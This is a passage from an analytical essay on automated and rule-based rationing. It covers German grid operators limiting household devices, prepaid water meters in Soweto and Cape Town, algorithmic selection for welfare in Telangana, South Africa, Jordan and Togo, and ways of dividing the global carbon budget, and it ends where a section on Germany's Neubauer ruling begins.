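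Owners also pay lower network charges. They can take a flat discount of €110 to €190 a year, depending on the area, or 60% off the unit price if the device has its own meter. Those who take the flat discount can also choose a network charge that varies with the time of day and is lower when demand on the network is low.

A household can let the operator control each device directly, or it can accept a cap on the total power its controllable devices draw from the grid and use an energy management system to divide that power among them. The second arrangement gives the resident more say. Someone who needs to charge the car tonight can turn down the heat pump, and can also use power from her own solar panels on top of the cap. Direct control takes no account of those panels, as VDE FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, points out.

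Operators must publish when and how they intervened, in a standard format on a joint website, and must take past interventions into account when they plan new cables. Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility, describes the limits as a temporary measure until the network is expanded. Without the publishing and planning rules, a utility could find it cheaper to limit the same street's electricity every winter evening than to dig up the street and lay new cables. The published record lets neighbours and the regulator notice if a utility does this.

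### German experience to 2026

The rules require operators to base their use of these powers on real-time measurements. So far they have had little chance to do so, because only about 5.5% of Germany's metering points had a smart meter at the end of 2025, according to *Smart Data für das Smart Grid* (Diehl, Lilienkamp and colleagues, 2026). Until they have the data, operators may limit devices preventively, based on a forecast, for up to 24 months. Diehl and colleagues call the present limits blunt because they apply a blanket cap on quantity.

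The best account of how the system works in practice is *Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse der Prozesskette für eine netzorientierte Steuerung nach §14a EnWG* (Weitzel, Echternacht and colleagues, 2026), a study of the network operator Schleswig-Holstein Netz. Smart meters and local substations send readings about once a minute. One program estimates the load on the network and picks the devices to turn down, and another checks that the choice is plausible. The command then passes through several other computer systems, some of which the network operator doesn't run, to a control box in the home. The box turns down the device through a relay or a data link.

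The weak points are mostly outside the operator's own programs, which the study assumes are each available 99.5% of the time. A single smart meter with a mobile connection is available only about 91% of the time. In the study's example, a local network with 80 connections needs readings from 12 smart meters at once, and all the necessary data would arrive only 29.9% of the time. The operator expects this network to be overloaded for about 40 hours a year, and on these figures it would lack complete data for 28 of them. Ordering data from one spare meter would cut this to about 15 hours. The company had only recently begun to control individual devices, in a pilot project, so Weitzel and colleagues had to estimate the chance that six devices would all be controllable at a given moment. They put it at 38.9%.

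Weitzel and colleagues also considered what to do if the central software fails. One possible fallback is to turn down every controllable device in all the local networks that might overload. The company expects to have about 3,500 such networks, with six to ten devices in each. The fallback would therefore limit 21,000 to 35,000 devices, most of them on streets with no overload. This would protect the cables, and the 4.2 kW minimum would keep the harm small. They suggest checking whether operators could confine the fallback to the hours when networks have overloaded in the past, which seems clearly better.

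Some operators have also been slow to provide the network tariff reductions they owe customers in return. Bundesnetzagentur's *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulator threatened two of them with fines in May after complaints, many about the time-of-day charge. The regulator gave them until 30 September to comply.

### Prepaid water meters in Soweto

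A household can delay charging a car but not drinking water. South Africa's courts had to decide what that difference means for a remote limit in the *Mazibuko* case, which began in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto. The facts below come from Justice O'Regan's 2009 Constitutional Court judgment in *Lindiwe Mazibuko vs City of Johannesburg*.

Households in Phiri used to pay a flat charge for an assumed 20,000 litres a month. Average use in Soweto was 67,000 litres, including water that leaked from corroded pipes, and the city's water company couldn't account for three quarters of what it pumped there. From 2004 the city offered residents either a yard tap restricted to 6,000 litres a month or a prepaid meter that gave them 6,000 litres free each month, then shut off the water until they bought credit or a new month began. If they refused both, the city cut off their water after seven days' notice.

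Lindiwe Mazibuko refused a prepaid meter in March 2004. By her account, nobody told her about the other option, a yard tap. The city cut off her supply at the end of that month and reconnected it only in October, when she applied for the meter. All but eight of Phiri's 1,771 households accepted one of the two options, but this is very weak evidence of consent because the alternative was no water. A 2006 survey, in which residents rated their satisfaction at 8.11 out of 10, is better evidence for the city.

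Mazibuko and four neighbours sued. In 2008 the High Court declared the prepaid system unlawful and ordered the city to give them and others in the same position 50 litres of free water per person per day. In March 2009 the Supreme Court of Appeal lowered the figure to 42 litres. It agreed that the meters were unlawful but gave the city two years to correct its by-laws. That October the Constitutional Court set aside both orders, held that the meters were lawful and refused to set any amount.

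The Court gave two main reasons. First, the constitution obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve access to sufficient water progressively. The Court thought this doesn't let anyone claim a particular quantity immediately. Second, it thought judges were badly placed to choose a number, because experts had given many different answers, the right amount depends on how people get and use their water, and a fixed figure might become too rigid. The Court reasoned that elected governments should set the target, because voters can hold them to it and courts can still review whether it is reasonable.

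The government had in fact set one, a national minimum of 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month. The two amounts are equal only for a household of eight. The average Johannesburg household had 3.2 people, so 6,000 litres gave each of them about 60 litres a day. But in Phiri an average of 8.8 people lived on each plot, often in several dwellings that shared one connection, so each person got about 23 litres a day. Twenty people lived on Mazibuko's plot, and at 25 litres each per day they would have used up the month's free water in 12 days.

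The Court accepted that the city couldn't keep track of how many people lived on each plot, and that a bigger allowance for everyone would mostly benefit small households. By the time of the hearing, the city gave an extra 4,000 litres a month to households that registered as poor. But only 118,000 of the at least 500,000 households that seemed to qualify had registered, and even with the extra water, Mazibuko's plot would have had only about 17 litres per person per day.

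The ruling on procedure may matter even more for automated systems. South African law requires fair procedures, including reasonable notice and a chance to object, before a supplier limits or discontinues a household's water. Customers with ordinary meters who fell behind on payments got a final demand and could object, and those who proved they were poor kept a basic supply. The Court held that these protections did not apply to prepaid meters, because a prepaid meter only suspends the supply until the customer buys more. It said that giving notice and a hearing every time a customer's credit ran out would border on the absurd.

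That is true of a customer who forgot to buy credit, but for a family that can't afford any, the tap may stay shut for weeks, and nobody has to check whether there is a baby in the house. *Constitutional Water Rights Judgment Gets It Wrong* (2009), an article for the civil society news service SACSIS, criticised the outcome that same month. Its account of the case stressed the automatic cut-off and the size of the households.

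### Cape Town's daily allowance

Cape Town fitted poor households with a device that typically lets through 350 litres of water a day, then closes the valve until the next day. This improves on a monthly allowance because a household that uses too much is without water for hours instead of weeks. The daily limit also adds up to 10,500 litres a month, well above Johannesburg's basic 6,000.

According to City of Cape Town's *Apply for a Water Management Device*, a poor household that accepts a device also gets free installation, a one-time repair of faulty plumbing and all its water debts written off. In Politicsweb's *Water management device installed in mayor's home*, a mayor who had a device fitted at home argued that it would save water and protect residents from huge bills, usually caused by leaks. He calculated that it provided 44 litres each for a household of eight.

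With more than 14 people, though, the allowance falls below the national 25 litres per person. The African Water Commons Collective, an activist group that surveyed household needs, found 350 litres grossly insufficient for large households and for people living in backyard dwellings, according to UCT News (2021). Leaks make this worse because the device counts leaked water as used. Some residents told reporters that a leak had used up their allowance before they woke up, according to Bizcommunity. *An assessment of the social consequences of water management devices*, a thesis on the township of Samora Machel, also records residents' complaints that their water was frequently cut off before they had used their 350 litres.

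People in Cape Town call the device *ufudo*, the isiXhosa word for tortoise, because such meters "hide in their shell and we can't see what's going on inside". The software does little more than compare a count with a limit, but residents still couldn't tell a leak from a fault or a fair cut-off. Even a simple rule is therefore opaque if the equipment doesn't show people the count.

*Controlling Cape Town's poor through water management devices*, a thesis on the suburb of Saxonsea, found that the devices saved significant amounts of water, but objected that the city put the burden on poor households when it could have limited everyone. Other households could also have saved a lot. In December 2016, more than 100,000 households that were not registered as poor used over 20,000 litres a month, nearly twice what the device allows, according to GroundUp's *Water curbs*. A year later, during a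 severe drought, the number of households using that much had fallen to almost 20,000.

Consent was also less voluntary in Cape Town than in Xcel's program. A Cape Town household in arrears had to accept the device or be pursued by the city for the debt, while a Colorado customer who turned down AC Rewards lost only a small credit.

### Simple rules, and what a model would change

None of these four systems needs AI to set its limits. The South African meters count litres. Xcel decided when to call the event, and the programme's emergency rule removed the override. Germany's system is the most complicated because software estimates the load and picks the devices, but the 4.2 kW minimum is fixed and ordinary engineering calculations can do the rest. But a trained model could take over the estimating. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), an energy systems research group, points out that the German rules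 do not specify which estimation methods operators may use.

Johannesburg said it couldn't keep count of the people on each plot. A model might help by estimating the number from the pattern of water use, so that the twenty people on Mazibuko's plot get more than a couple living alone. But it might also count a leak as extra people, or undercount a family that uses little water. The household would then have to prove how many people live there to an official who might not know why the model's estimate was different.

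Letting a model change the daily allowance would also undermine the Constitutional Court's reasoning about notice. The Court rejected the need for a hearing before each cut-off partly because customers know how much water the meter provides and can plan around it. If a model gave a family 350 litres on Monday and 290 on Tuesday, they could no longer plan, and the case for warning them and letting them object would be much stronger.

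For electricity, the main risk is probably in which homes get chosen. Suppose a utility used the kind of records that Xcel said it would keep to train a model to pick the thermostats whose owners were least likely to opt out. The model would pick many empty houses, which is ideal, but it would also keep picking people who don't understand the thermostat or can't get up to reach it, because they never opt out. A fixed minimum like Germany's would limit the harm each time, but it wouldn't stop the same homes from being chosen repeatedly. To prevent that, the utility would need a second fixed rule, such as a maximum number of limited hours per home each year.

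## Automated decisions on who receives food and subsistence aid

Johannesburg gave every prepaid connection in Phiri the same 6,000 free litres of water. Programmes that hand out food or cash usually can't afford to help everyone, so the authority first decides who gets anything. Many governments now make that decision with a social registry, a database that combines records about households. The number of countries running one rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023).

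### From a database to a refusal

An applicant enters a name and an identity number. Software looks these up in other agencies' records, such as the vehicle register and the social security rolls, and produces a flag or a score. A flag marks a breach of a rule, such as one that denies cheap rice to families with a car. A score estimates how poor a household is from facts that are easier to check than income, such as the type of house or the number of children. Economists call this method a proxy means test. The authority then picks a cut-off, pays the households on one side and refuses the rest.

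An inclusion error, the opposite of an exclusion error, is a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it. Researchers usually report exclusion errors as a share of everyone entitled and inclusion errors as a share of everyone paid.

Suppose 100 households apply, 40 of them are entitled, and the score is a decent but imperfect guide to which ones. Moving the cut-off might then have these effects:

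| Households paid | Entitled and paid | Entitled but refused | Not entitled but paid | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 30% | 30% |
| 70 | 38 | 2 | 32 | 5% | 46% |

Increasing the number of payments from 40 to 70 reaches ten more entitled households, but also 20 that aren't entitled. To reduce both errors, the authority needs better information about the households. In the middle row the two errors are equal because the programme pays as many households as are entitled, so each wrong payment leaves one entitled household unpaid.

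Governments have a reason to care more about inclusion errors than exclusion errors, because inclusion errors cost money and auditors can find them in the accounts. When a system wrongly excludes a family, the government saves money, and officials may never hear of the error unless the family complains.

### Telangana's food cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, a food card let Bismillah Bee's family buy rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. Families don't qualify for a card if they earn too much, own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or include someone with a regular job. In 2016 the state began checking these conditions with Samagra Vedika, software first built for the Hyderabad police that searches up to 30 government databases. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes the results.

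Indian records often spell the same name or address differently, so the software uses machine learning to judge whether two entries belong to the same person. This adds a second cut-off, which no food law mentions, for how similar two entries must be to count as a match. With a looser cut-off, the state catches more car owners whose names are misspelt but also attributes more cars to the wrong families.

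Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, was refused a card in 2021 because the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then told her that her family earned too much, which was also untrue, according to the investigation. Officials had been allowed to overrule the software all along, but they had to supply reasons and evidence to do so, and didn't have to supply either to agree with it.

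It is hard to say how many families had the same experience. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* reports that the state admitted in an affidavit to cancelling 1,861,171 cards since 2014, most of them as "bogus" or "duplicate". Samagra Vedika started two years into that period, so it can't have caused all the cancellations. The Caravan also points to deep flaws in how officials linked ration records to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

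In April 2022, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered Telangana to make field checks of every ration card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. Their order, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), doesn't mention Samagra Vedika. According to the petition, 1.9 million cardholders had lost their cards without a hearing. The High Court had dismissed the petition because the covid lockdown was over.

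By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a check and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center investigation treats this as a minimum for the share of cards wrongly cancelled, but it covers only families who applied and received a decision. It could be too high, because families with a good case were more likely to apply, and some that qualified in 2022 may not have qualified when they lost the card. It could also be too low, because it leaves out families that had moved away or given up. The state had claimed that the software tied a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. That rate measures something different, so neither number refutes the other. Still, more than 15,000 families had been going without cheap food that the state, after checking, agreed they should have.

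Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for the state's information technology, replied that the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that departments had tested the software and found it highly accurate. His point about corruption is fair, since an official who can refuse a card can also ask for a bribe. The claim of accuracy is impossible to check, because the state refused to release the source code, citing the supplier's rights over it, and the supplier declined an interview. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that a state which has paid for such a system must find enough fraud to justify the cost, and so has an incentive to accept more false matches. *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (South First, January 2024) reported that the state was using the same software to screen applications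 for new cards.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 as six months of covid relief, mainly for working-age adults without an income. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to roughly 8 million people.

In the first database checks, 2.1 million of the 3.3 million refused applications failed because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. The social security agency, SASSA, later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million refusals, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong. A person may appear in such a database only because they once had a job.

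In April 2022 the government added a monthly check of every applicant's bank account. Anyone who received R350 or more in a month could lose the grant. The Department of Social Development had R44 billion, enough for 10.5 million people, and said it added the check to stay within that budget. Only 5.2 million people qualified, so paying each of them R350 a month would have used about half the money. In August the government raised the threshold to R624, and by October it was paying about 7.5 million people.

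The bank check also wrongly treated deposits as income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes that a deposit might be a loan or money received for somebody else. Applicants could appeal only online. According to allAfrica, the campaigners who challenged the system told the court that 99% of appeals were rejected. That could mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that the appeals merely repeated the same database search.

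The campaigners were the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the movement #PayTheGrants. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them. He declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. He ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income threshold over time. Gaffley reads the case as a demand for close monitoring and doesn't think it makes automated decisions unlawful in themselves.

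Twala held that the two agencies in charge had used procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified, in order to stay within budget, as Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, told Daily Maverick that the Treasury had fixed the budget without estimating how many people were in need, which left the agencies to find ways of keeping numbers down. On this account, many of the exclusion errors helped the government limit spending, and better software alone would not have removed them.

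An income cut-off can also become stricter without anyone changing it. In 2022 the government set the threshold at R624, which was then the food poverty line, the income below which a person can't afford enough to eat. The line has since risen to R855, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026), but the threshold is still R624. The system therefore refuses someone with R700 a month, even though that income is now below the food poverty line. An audit that compared decisions with the regulations would count this refusal as correct.

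The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that its lawyers argued the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. That is about four times the grant's 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion. allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* reports that the Treasury also says Twala wrongly assumed a duty to budget for around 18 million people instead of 8 to 10 million. Cost is a strong argument about how many people should qualify, but a much weaker defence of refusing someone because of a false match or a loan from a cousin.

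The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the Department of Social Development later told Parliament it couldn't finalise a permanent income support policy without the judgment. While the appeal is pending, the High Court's order doesn't change how the grant works. The government has extended the grant to March 2028.

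### Jordan's ranking of the poor

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps finance, relies mainly on a ranking to select households. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so most would have received nothing even if the ranking had been perfectly accurate.

The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first removes applicants who fail basic conditions. It then estimates each remaining household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, ranks the households, and pays from the poorest upwards until the places run out. The others receive a message that they are "not among the poorest". Successful families get 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The fund previously used the algorithm to set these amounts too, but stopped after people complained that the results were arbitrary and confusing.

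Using more electricity or water lowers a family's ranking and its chance of getting money, because the fund believes that high consumption can imply high income. That is probably true on average, but Human Rights Watch cites a survey in Amman in which almost 75% of low-to-middle-income households lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. It also notes that poor families often can't replace old, wasteful appliances. Nearly everyone it asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, against a median of 300. Because it had sought these people out for interviews, the figures show that poor households can be heavy users, but not how common that is. Some families also share a meter, so the fund could easily mistake two poor households for a single better-off household.

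A rule about declared income can do more direct damage. Applicants must report an income of at least about 80% of their living expenses. If that figure is higher than the algorithm's estimate of their income, the ranking uses it instead. A man who earns 100 dinars and spends 300 can't submit a truthful form. If he claims to earn 300, the form is accepted but he drops down the ranking. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had inflated their income or understated their expenses. The fund said it introduced the limit after an audit found people declaring no income and high expenses. The limit may have stopped some false claims, but it also forced other applicants to misreport their finances.

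Cars have a similar effect. A car less than five years old disqualifies a family, and an older one lowers its chances. In the village of Burbaita, where people use old vehicles to fetch water, a community activist had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name. Such transfers make the vehicle register less reliable for identifying who is poor.

One exclusion comes directly from the law. The algorithm counts only Jordanian citizens as household members, and Jordanian women generally can't pass citizenship to their children. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counts as a household of one. Better data would not change this, because the software applies the rule as written.

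The National Aid Fund replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, apart from owning a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of the families it pays own cars. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing". The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty in Jordan, and said it was helping the fund refine the algorithm. The government also cited a simulation by Bank staff in which the ranking approximated households' poverty well. These replies are compatible with the interviews, because a ranking can be right about most families and badly wrong about some. Outsiders cannot tell how many families are badly misranked without the weights and error rates.

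Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to drop the ranking and pay benefits to everyone in broad groups, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, which is under 1% of GDP, and slightly above 2% of GDP by 2035. Paying whole groups would remove most of the guesswork about income, but for any given budget it would mean smaller payments to the poorest.

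### Phone records in Togo

The most favourable evidence for automated selection comes from Togo, which had no comprehensive social registry. Its cash programme, Novissi, used a trained model to estimate which households were poorest from their mobile phone records, with the aim of reaching the poorest 29%. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, summarises the evaluation that Aiken, Bellue and others published in *Nature* in 2022:

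| Method | Share of eligible households missed |
|---|---|
| The government's geographic options | 55 to 67% |
| Phone model, rural evaluation | 53% |
| Phone model, nationwide simulation | 50% |
| Fully calibrated proxy means test | About 37% |

In the rural evaluation, 47% of the households the model selected were eligible, and it selected 47% of the eligible households. The figures match because the programme had as many places as there were eligible households. For comparison, picking 29% of households at random would miss 71% of the poorest.

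The model was far better than chance and somewhat better than choosing recipients by location, although it beat the best geographic option by only two points. A full registry would have been clearly better, but Togo didn't have one, and families in a crisis can't wait for one. A model that misses half the poor is a reasonable way to send out emergency money quickly, but it is a poor basis for a permanent programme because the government then has time to visit people and add those the phone records missed, including anyone without a phone.

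The 37% figure may also make the registry look better than it is. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44%. Surveying every household also costs money that could have gone to the poor. A 2025 study, also led by Aiken, compared the cost-effectiveness of phone models and proxy means tests at national scale.

### How scarcity changes a ranking

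Even a ranking that measures need perfectly can treat groups very differently, and the difference depends on how much aid is available. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple designs. In strict ranking, the authority serves each category in order until the places run out. Suppose there are B places, S people rank above the category where the places run out, and that category has n members. Everyone in a higher category gets a place, each of the n members has a (B − S)/n chance of getting one, and nobody in a lower category gets one. In the other design, every category receives a fixed share of the places, so that none goes without.

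Moon and Guha then look at groups that cut across the categories. Under strict ranking, a group with few members in the top category gets almost nothing when places are scarce. In one of their examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, so the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each, the gap is still 39 points, but the first group is now only about 20 times as likely to get help. A cut of the same size would widen the relative gap, even with the same algorithm.

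Moon and Guha apply this to homeless people in a large North American city, using shelter data from October 2024. Their rule houses families before single adults and ignores refugee status, but refugees are more likely to be in families. With enough housing for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get a place, so they calculate that refugees have a 26% better chance. If families instead get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the advantage shrinks to 13%.

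Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to see the small gap in percentage points, while the people waiting notice how much better somebody else's odds are. They base this on other researchers' fieldwork and didn't survey those people themselves. The choice of measure matters because the disparity ratio defined at the start compares losses. Here 95.6% of non-refugees and 94.5% of refugees go without, giving a ratio of 1.01, which looks like almost perfect equality. An auditor who expects severe scarcity should calculate the ratio both for people who go without aid and for people who receive it, at several budget levels.

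Strict ranking may still be right. Moon and Guha chose the 70 and 30 arbitrarily. The number of homes is also fixed, so giving some to single adults keeps some families in the shelter, which is a worse outcome if the families are in greater danger. Moon and Guha's model also assumes that everyone within a category has the same chance, so it leaves out errors in the scores.

### AllotNet and the rule against automatic refusal

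Severe scarcity is now normal in humanitarian aid. Nowak reports that official development assistance fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025. The UN's humanitarian plan for 2026 counts 239 million people in need and aims to help 135 million of them, or 87 million in its core version. Nowak thinks nobody can set priorities on this scale by hand, and proposes that software may queue cases for a person to review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

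AllotNet is a small model built around this rule. It is meant to learn from a six-language survey in which people answer 27 dilemmas about whom to help first. The model scores each household on seven criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more likely people would be to choose that household first. To allow for moral disagreement, the model mixes eight sets of weights according to a participant's background. A planner then builds a queue that fits the budget, and a human reviewer can veto its suggestions or change the weights. Other researchers have tried a similar approach to matching food donations with recipients.

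So far Nowak has trained the model only on a synthetic population whose moral preferences he set himself. He generated 104 million responses from this population and tested whether the model could recover those preferences. It passed all 16 checks, although he says two of them are weaker than their titles suggest. This is a sensible test of the mathematics, since with real answers there would be nothing to check the result against. It can't show whether real people's judgements fit the model, or whether the queue would serve real families well.

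Nowak compared one of the model's scores with a standard measure of food consumption in four real household surveys. The correlation was 0.70 to 0.80 in three of them and 0.29 in the fourth, where all the income figures were estimates. He acknowledges that some of the agreement arises because food consumption is one of the inputs to the score.

The model is also only partly transparent. A reviewer can read the weights and ask why a household ranks where it does, but the published paper labels the criteria A1 to A7 and withholds their names until August 2030 to avoid influencing survey respondents. That is reasonable for research, but an agency that used the model before the names were released could not properly explain a refusal to a family.

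The rule against automatic refusal would probably have helped in Telangana and South Africa, where a false match could end a family's support. It does less in a programme like Jordan's. If 400,000 households are queuing for 120,000 places, most will never get one. They receive no money even though the software has not rejected them, and they may have no decision to appeal against.

Jordan would also need about 90 staff to review each application once, assuming each person handled 20 cases a day for 220 days a year, or 4,400 in total. These reviewers would be under pressure to approve the software's ranking without much thought, and Nowak himself doesn't treat human oversight as a guarantee. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight when public authorities use AI to judge eligibility for essential benefits.

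A cheaper version would use human reviewers only for refusals. The software could approve clear cases by itself, but an official would have to give reasons and evidence before refusing anyone, the reverse of the arrangement in Telangana. Each case would also need a deadline, and applicants would receive a provisional payment if the office missed it. More ineligible people would receive aid under this system, but a government can cap the cost of those errors.

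## Carbon budgets, carbon allowances and climate spending

Scientists have to estimate a carbon budget before anyone can divide it. Nobody can measure how much carbon dioxide the world may still emit the way Sri Lankan officials could count the fuel in their tanks before rationing it.

### How much is left

Warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to the total amount people have emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into a limit on total emissions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a limit of 1.5°C above the 1850 to 1900 average. It estimates that human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025 and that other pollutants will add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for further carbon dioxide emissions. At the central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted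 from the middle of the 2016 to 2025 period. Forster and colleagues then subtract about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it for emissions from that midpoint to the end of 2025 and the rest for effects such as thawing permafrost. Their published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, slightly less than these rounded figures imply.

The latest estimate of the remaining budget is 150 billion tonnes, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published on 10 November. This is higher than the June estimate even though the world kept emitting in between, which gives some idea of how rough both estimates are. The world will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes this year, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years. Forster and colleagues say their own estimates could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the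 whole remaining budget, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants.

The budget also depends on how much risk people will accept. The 130 billion tonnes give only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget for an 83% chance at 30 billion, which the world would use up this year. The Global Carbon Project's previous edition put the budget for 2°C at 1,055 billion. Scientists can estimate these odds, but governments have to decide which risk to take. They may no longer be able to choose 1.5°C, since the UN declared in September that the world would miss that target within years, as Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports.

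### Dividing the budget among countries

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government proposes its own emissions target, and no international body assigns national shares of the global carbon budget. Researchers, courts and campaigners still calculate shares so that they can compare those targets with them.

Suppose 200 units of the carbon budget remain. Group A has 75% of the world's people and produces 40% of its emissions, while group B has 25% of the people and produces 60% of the emissions.

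| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 150 | 50 |
| Shares of current emissions | 80 | 120 |
| Even blend of the two | 115 | 85 |

If p is a group's share of people, e its share of emissions and w the weight on people, the group gets

200 × (w × p + (1 − w) × e).

The even blend sets w at 0.5, and each increase of 0.1 moves seven units from B to A. Raupach and colleagues used this kind of blend in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (2014), where countries could disagree about a single number.

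The practical argument for using current emissions is that people in B already rely on gas boilers, steelworks and long drives to work, and can't replace them all at once. But the rule gives the most to whoever has polluted the most, the same flaw as in rationing electricity by past use. Equal shares per person avoid this and are easy to explain, though they ignore differences in climate, wealth and history.

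Counting past emissions can change the result completely. Suppose the world has already emitted 1,800 units, 450 of them from A and 1,350 from B. If everyone has an equal claim to all 2,000 units, past and future, A should get 1,500 and could still emit 1,050. B should get 500 and has exceeded its share by 850. But only 200 units remain, so no division of them can satisfy this rule. B would have to pay A or remove carbon dioxide from the air. The result also depends on the year counting starts, and B will probably favour a recent one.

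Another approach is to ask more of those who can afford more. The EU does this for emissions from transport, buildings, farming and some other sectors. It bases national targets for 2030 mainly on GDP per person, with adjustments for cost, so Germany must cut these emissions by 50% from 2005 levels and Bulgaria by 10%.

Different ways of dividing a carbon budget give real countries very different shares. China has about 17% of the world's people and produces 32% of its fossil emissions. It would get about 26 billion tonnes of a 150-billion-tonne budget divided by population, or 48 billion if the budget were divided by current fossil emissions. At its present rate of emissions, China would use up the smaller amount in about two years and the larger in about four.

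A model can calculate the consequences of each of these rules. For example, if B emits 30 units a year and cuts its emissions to zero at a constant rate, a share of 50 gives it three years and four months, while a share of 120 gives it eight years. Whether it is reasonable to ask people in B to replace every boiler in three years, or to ask A to stay poor so that they don't have to, is a moral and political question that no model can settle.

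### Where models enter climate policy

Governments often plan with models that minimise the cost of staying within a carbon budget. These work like the optimiser in a power shortage, with total cost as the objective function and the carbon budget as a constraint. The result is a pathway, such as a given number of heat pumps by 2035 and wind farms by 2040. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a global model places the cuts where they are cheapest, often in poorer countries. Richer countries could still pay for these cuts, but the pathway doesn't include that payment.

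Some models also compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Most of the damage comes later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which the model reduces the value of a cost or benefit for each year of delay. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the UK government used a rate of about 1.4%, and the American economist William Nordhaus has used rates of around 4%. £1,000 of flood damage in fifty years counts as about £500 today at 1.4%, but about £140 at 4%. A model with the higher rate will therefore recommend slower cuts, even if the damage estimates are the same.

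Regional weights are harder to spot. An extra $100 means much more to someone who lives on $2,000 a year than to someone with $50,000, so a model that maximised the world's total well-being would move a lot of money to poor regions. Modellers who want to study climate policy without that result often add Negishi weights, which cancel the incentive to redistribute. Under one common assumption about well-being, the person with $50,000 then gets 25 times the weight of the person with $2,000. The weights are added for a technical reason, but a minister who reads only the recommended pathway would not know that the model uses them.

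AI enters mainly as a way to get answers faster. Şimşek, in *Information is Physical*, a working paper mostly about AI's own environmental costs, notes that it can speed up climate and energy-scheduling models and refine the design of carbon markets. A trained emulator, for instance, learns from many runs of a slow climate model and then imitates it in seconds. Officials can use it to compare thousands of policies, although its answers become less reliable for conditions unlike those in its training runs. (The emulators behind Forster and colleagues' budget, called MAGICC and FaIR, are simplified physical models and don't depend on AI.)

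Other researchers simulate climate negotiations. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang et al., 2022) presents RICE-N, a simulation in which trained agents represent regions of the world economy. The agents choose how much to save, trade and cut emissions, and they bargain with each other under rules that the researchers can change. Researchers can use the simulation to check whether a proposed treaty rewards countries for cheating. The results are weak evidence of what real governments would do, because the agents are trained to maximise a score for their region and don't face elections.

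All of these systems advise, and no government is known to let a model set its carbon budget. The closest thing to automatic allocation is probably the way the EU gives some factories free permits under its emissions trading system. A formula determines the number of permits, based largely on a factory's output and a benchmark for its industry, but legislators wrote the formula and officials approve the results. The larger danger at present is that politicians treat a pathway as a scientific finding and never discuss the discount rate or the weights behind it.

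### Germany's Neubauer ruling

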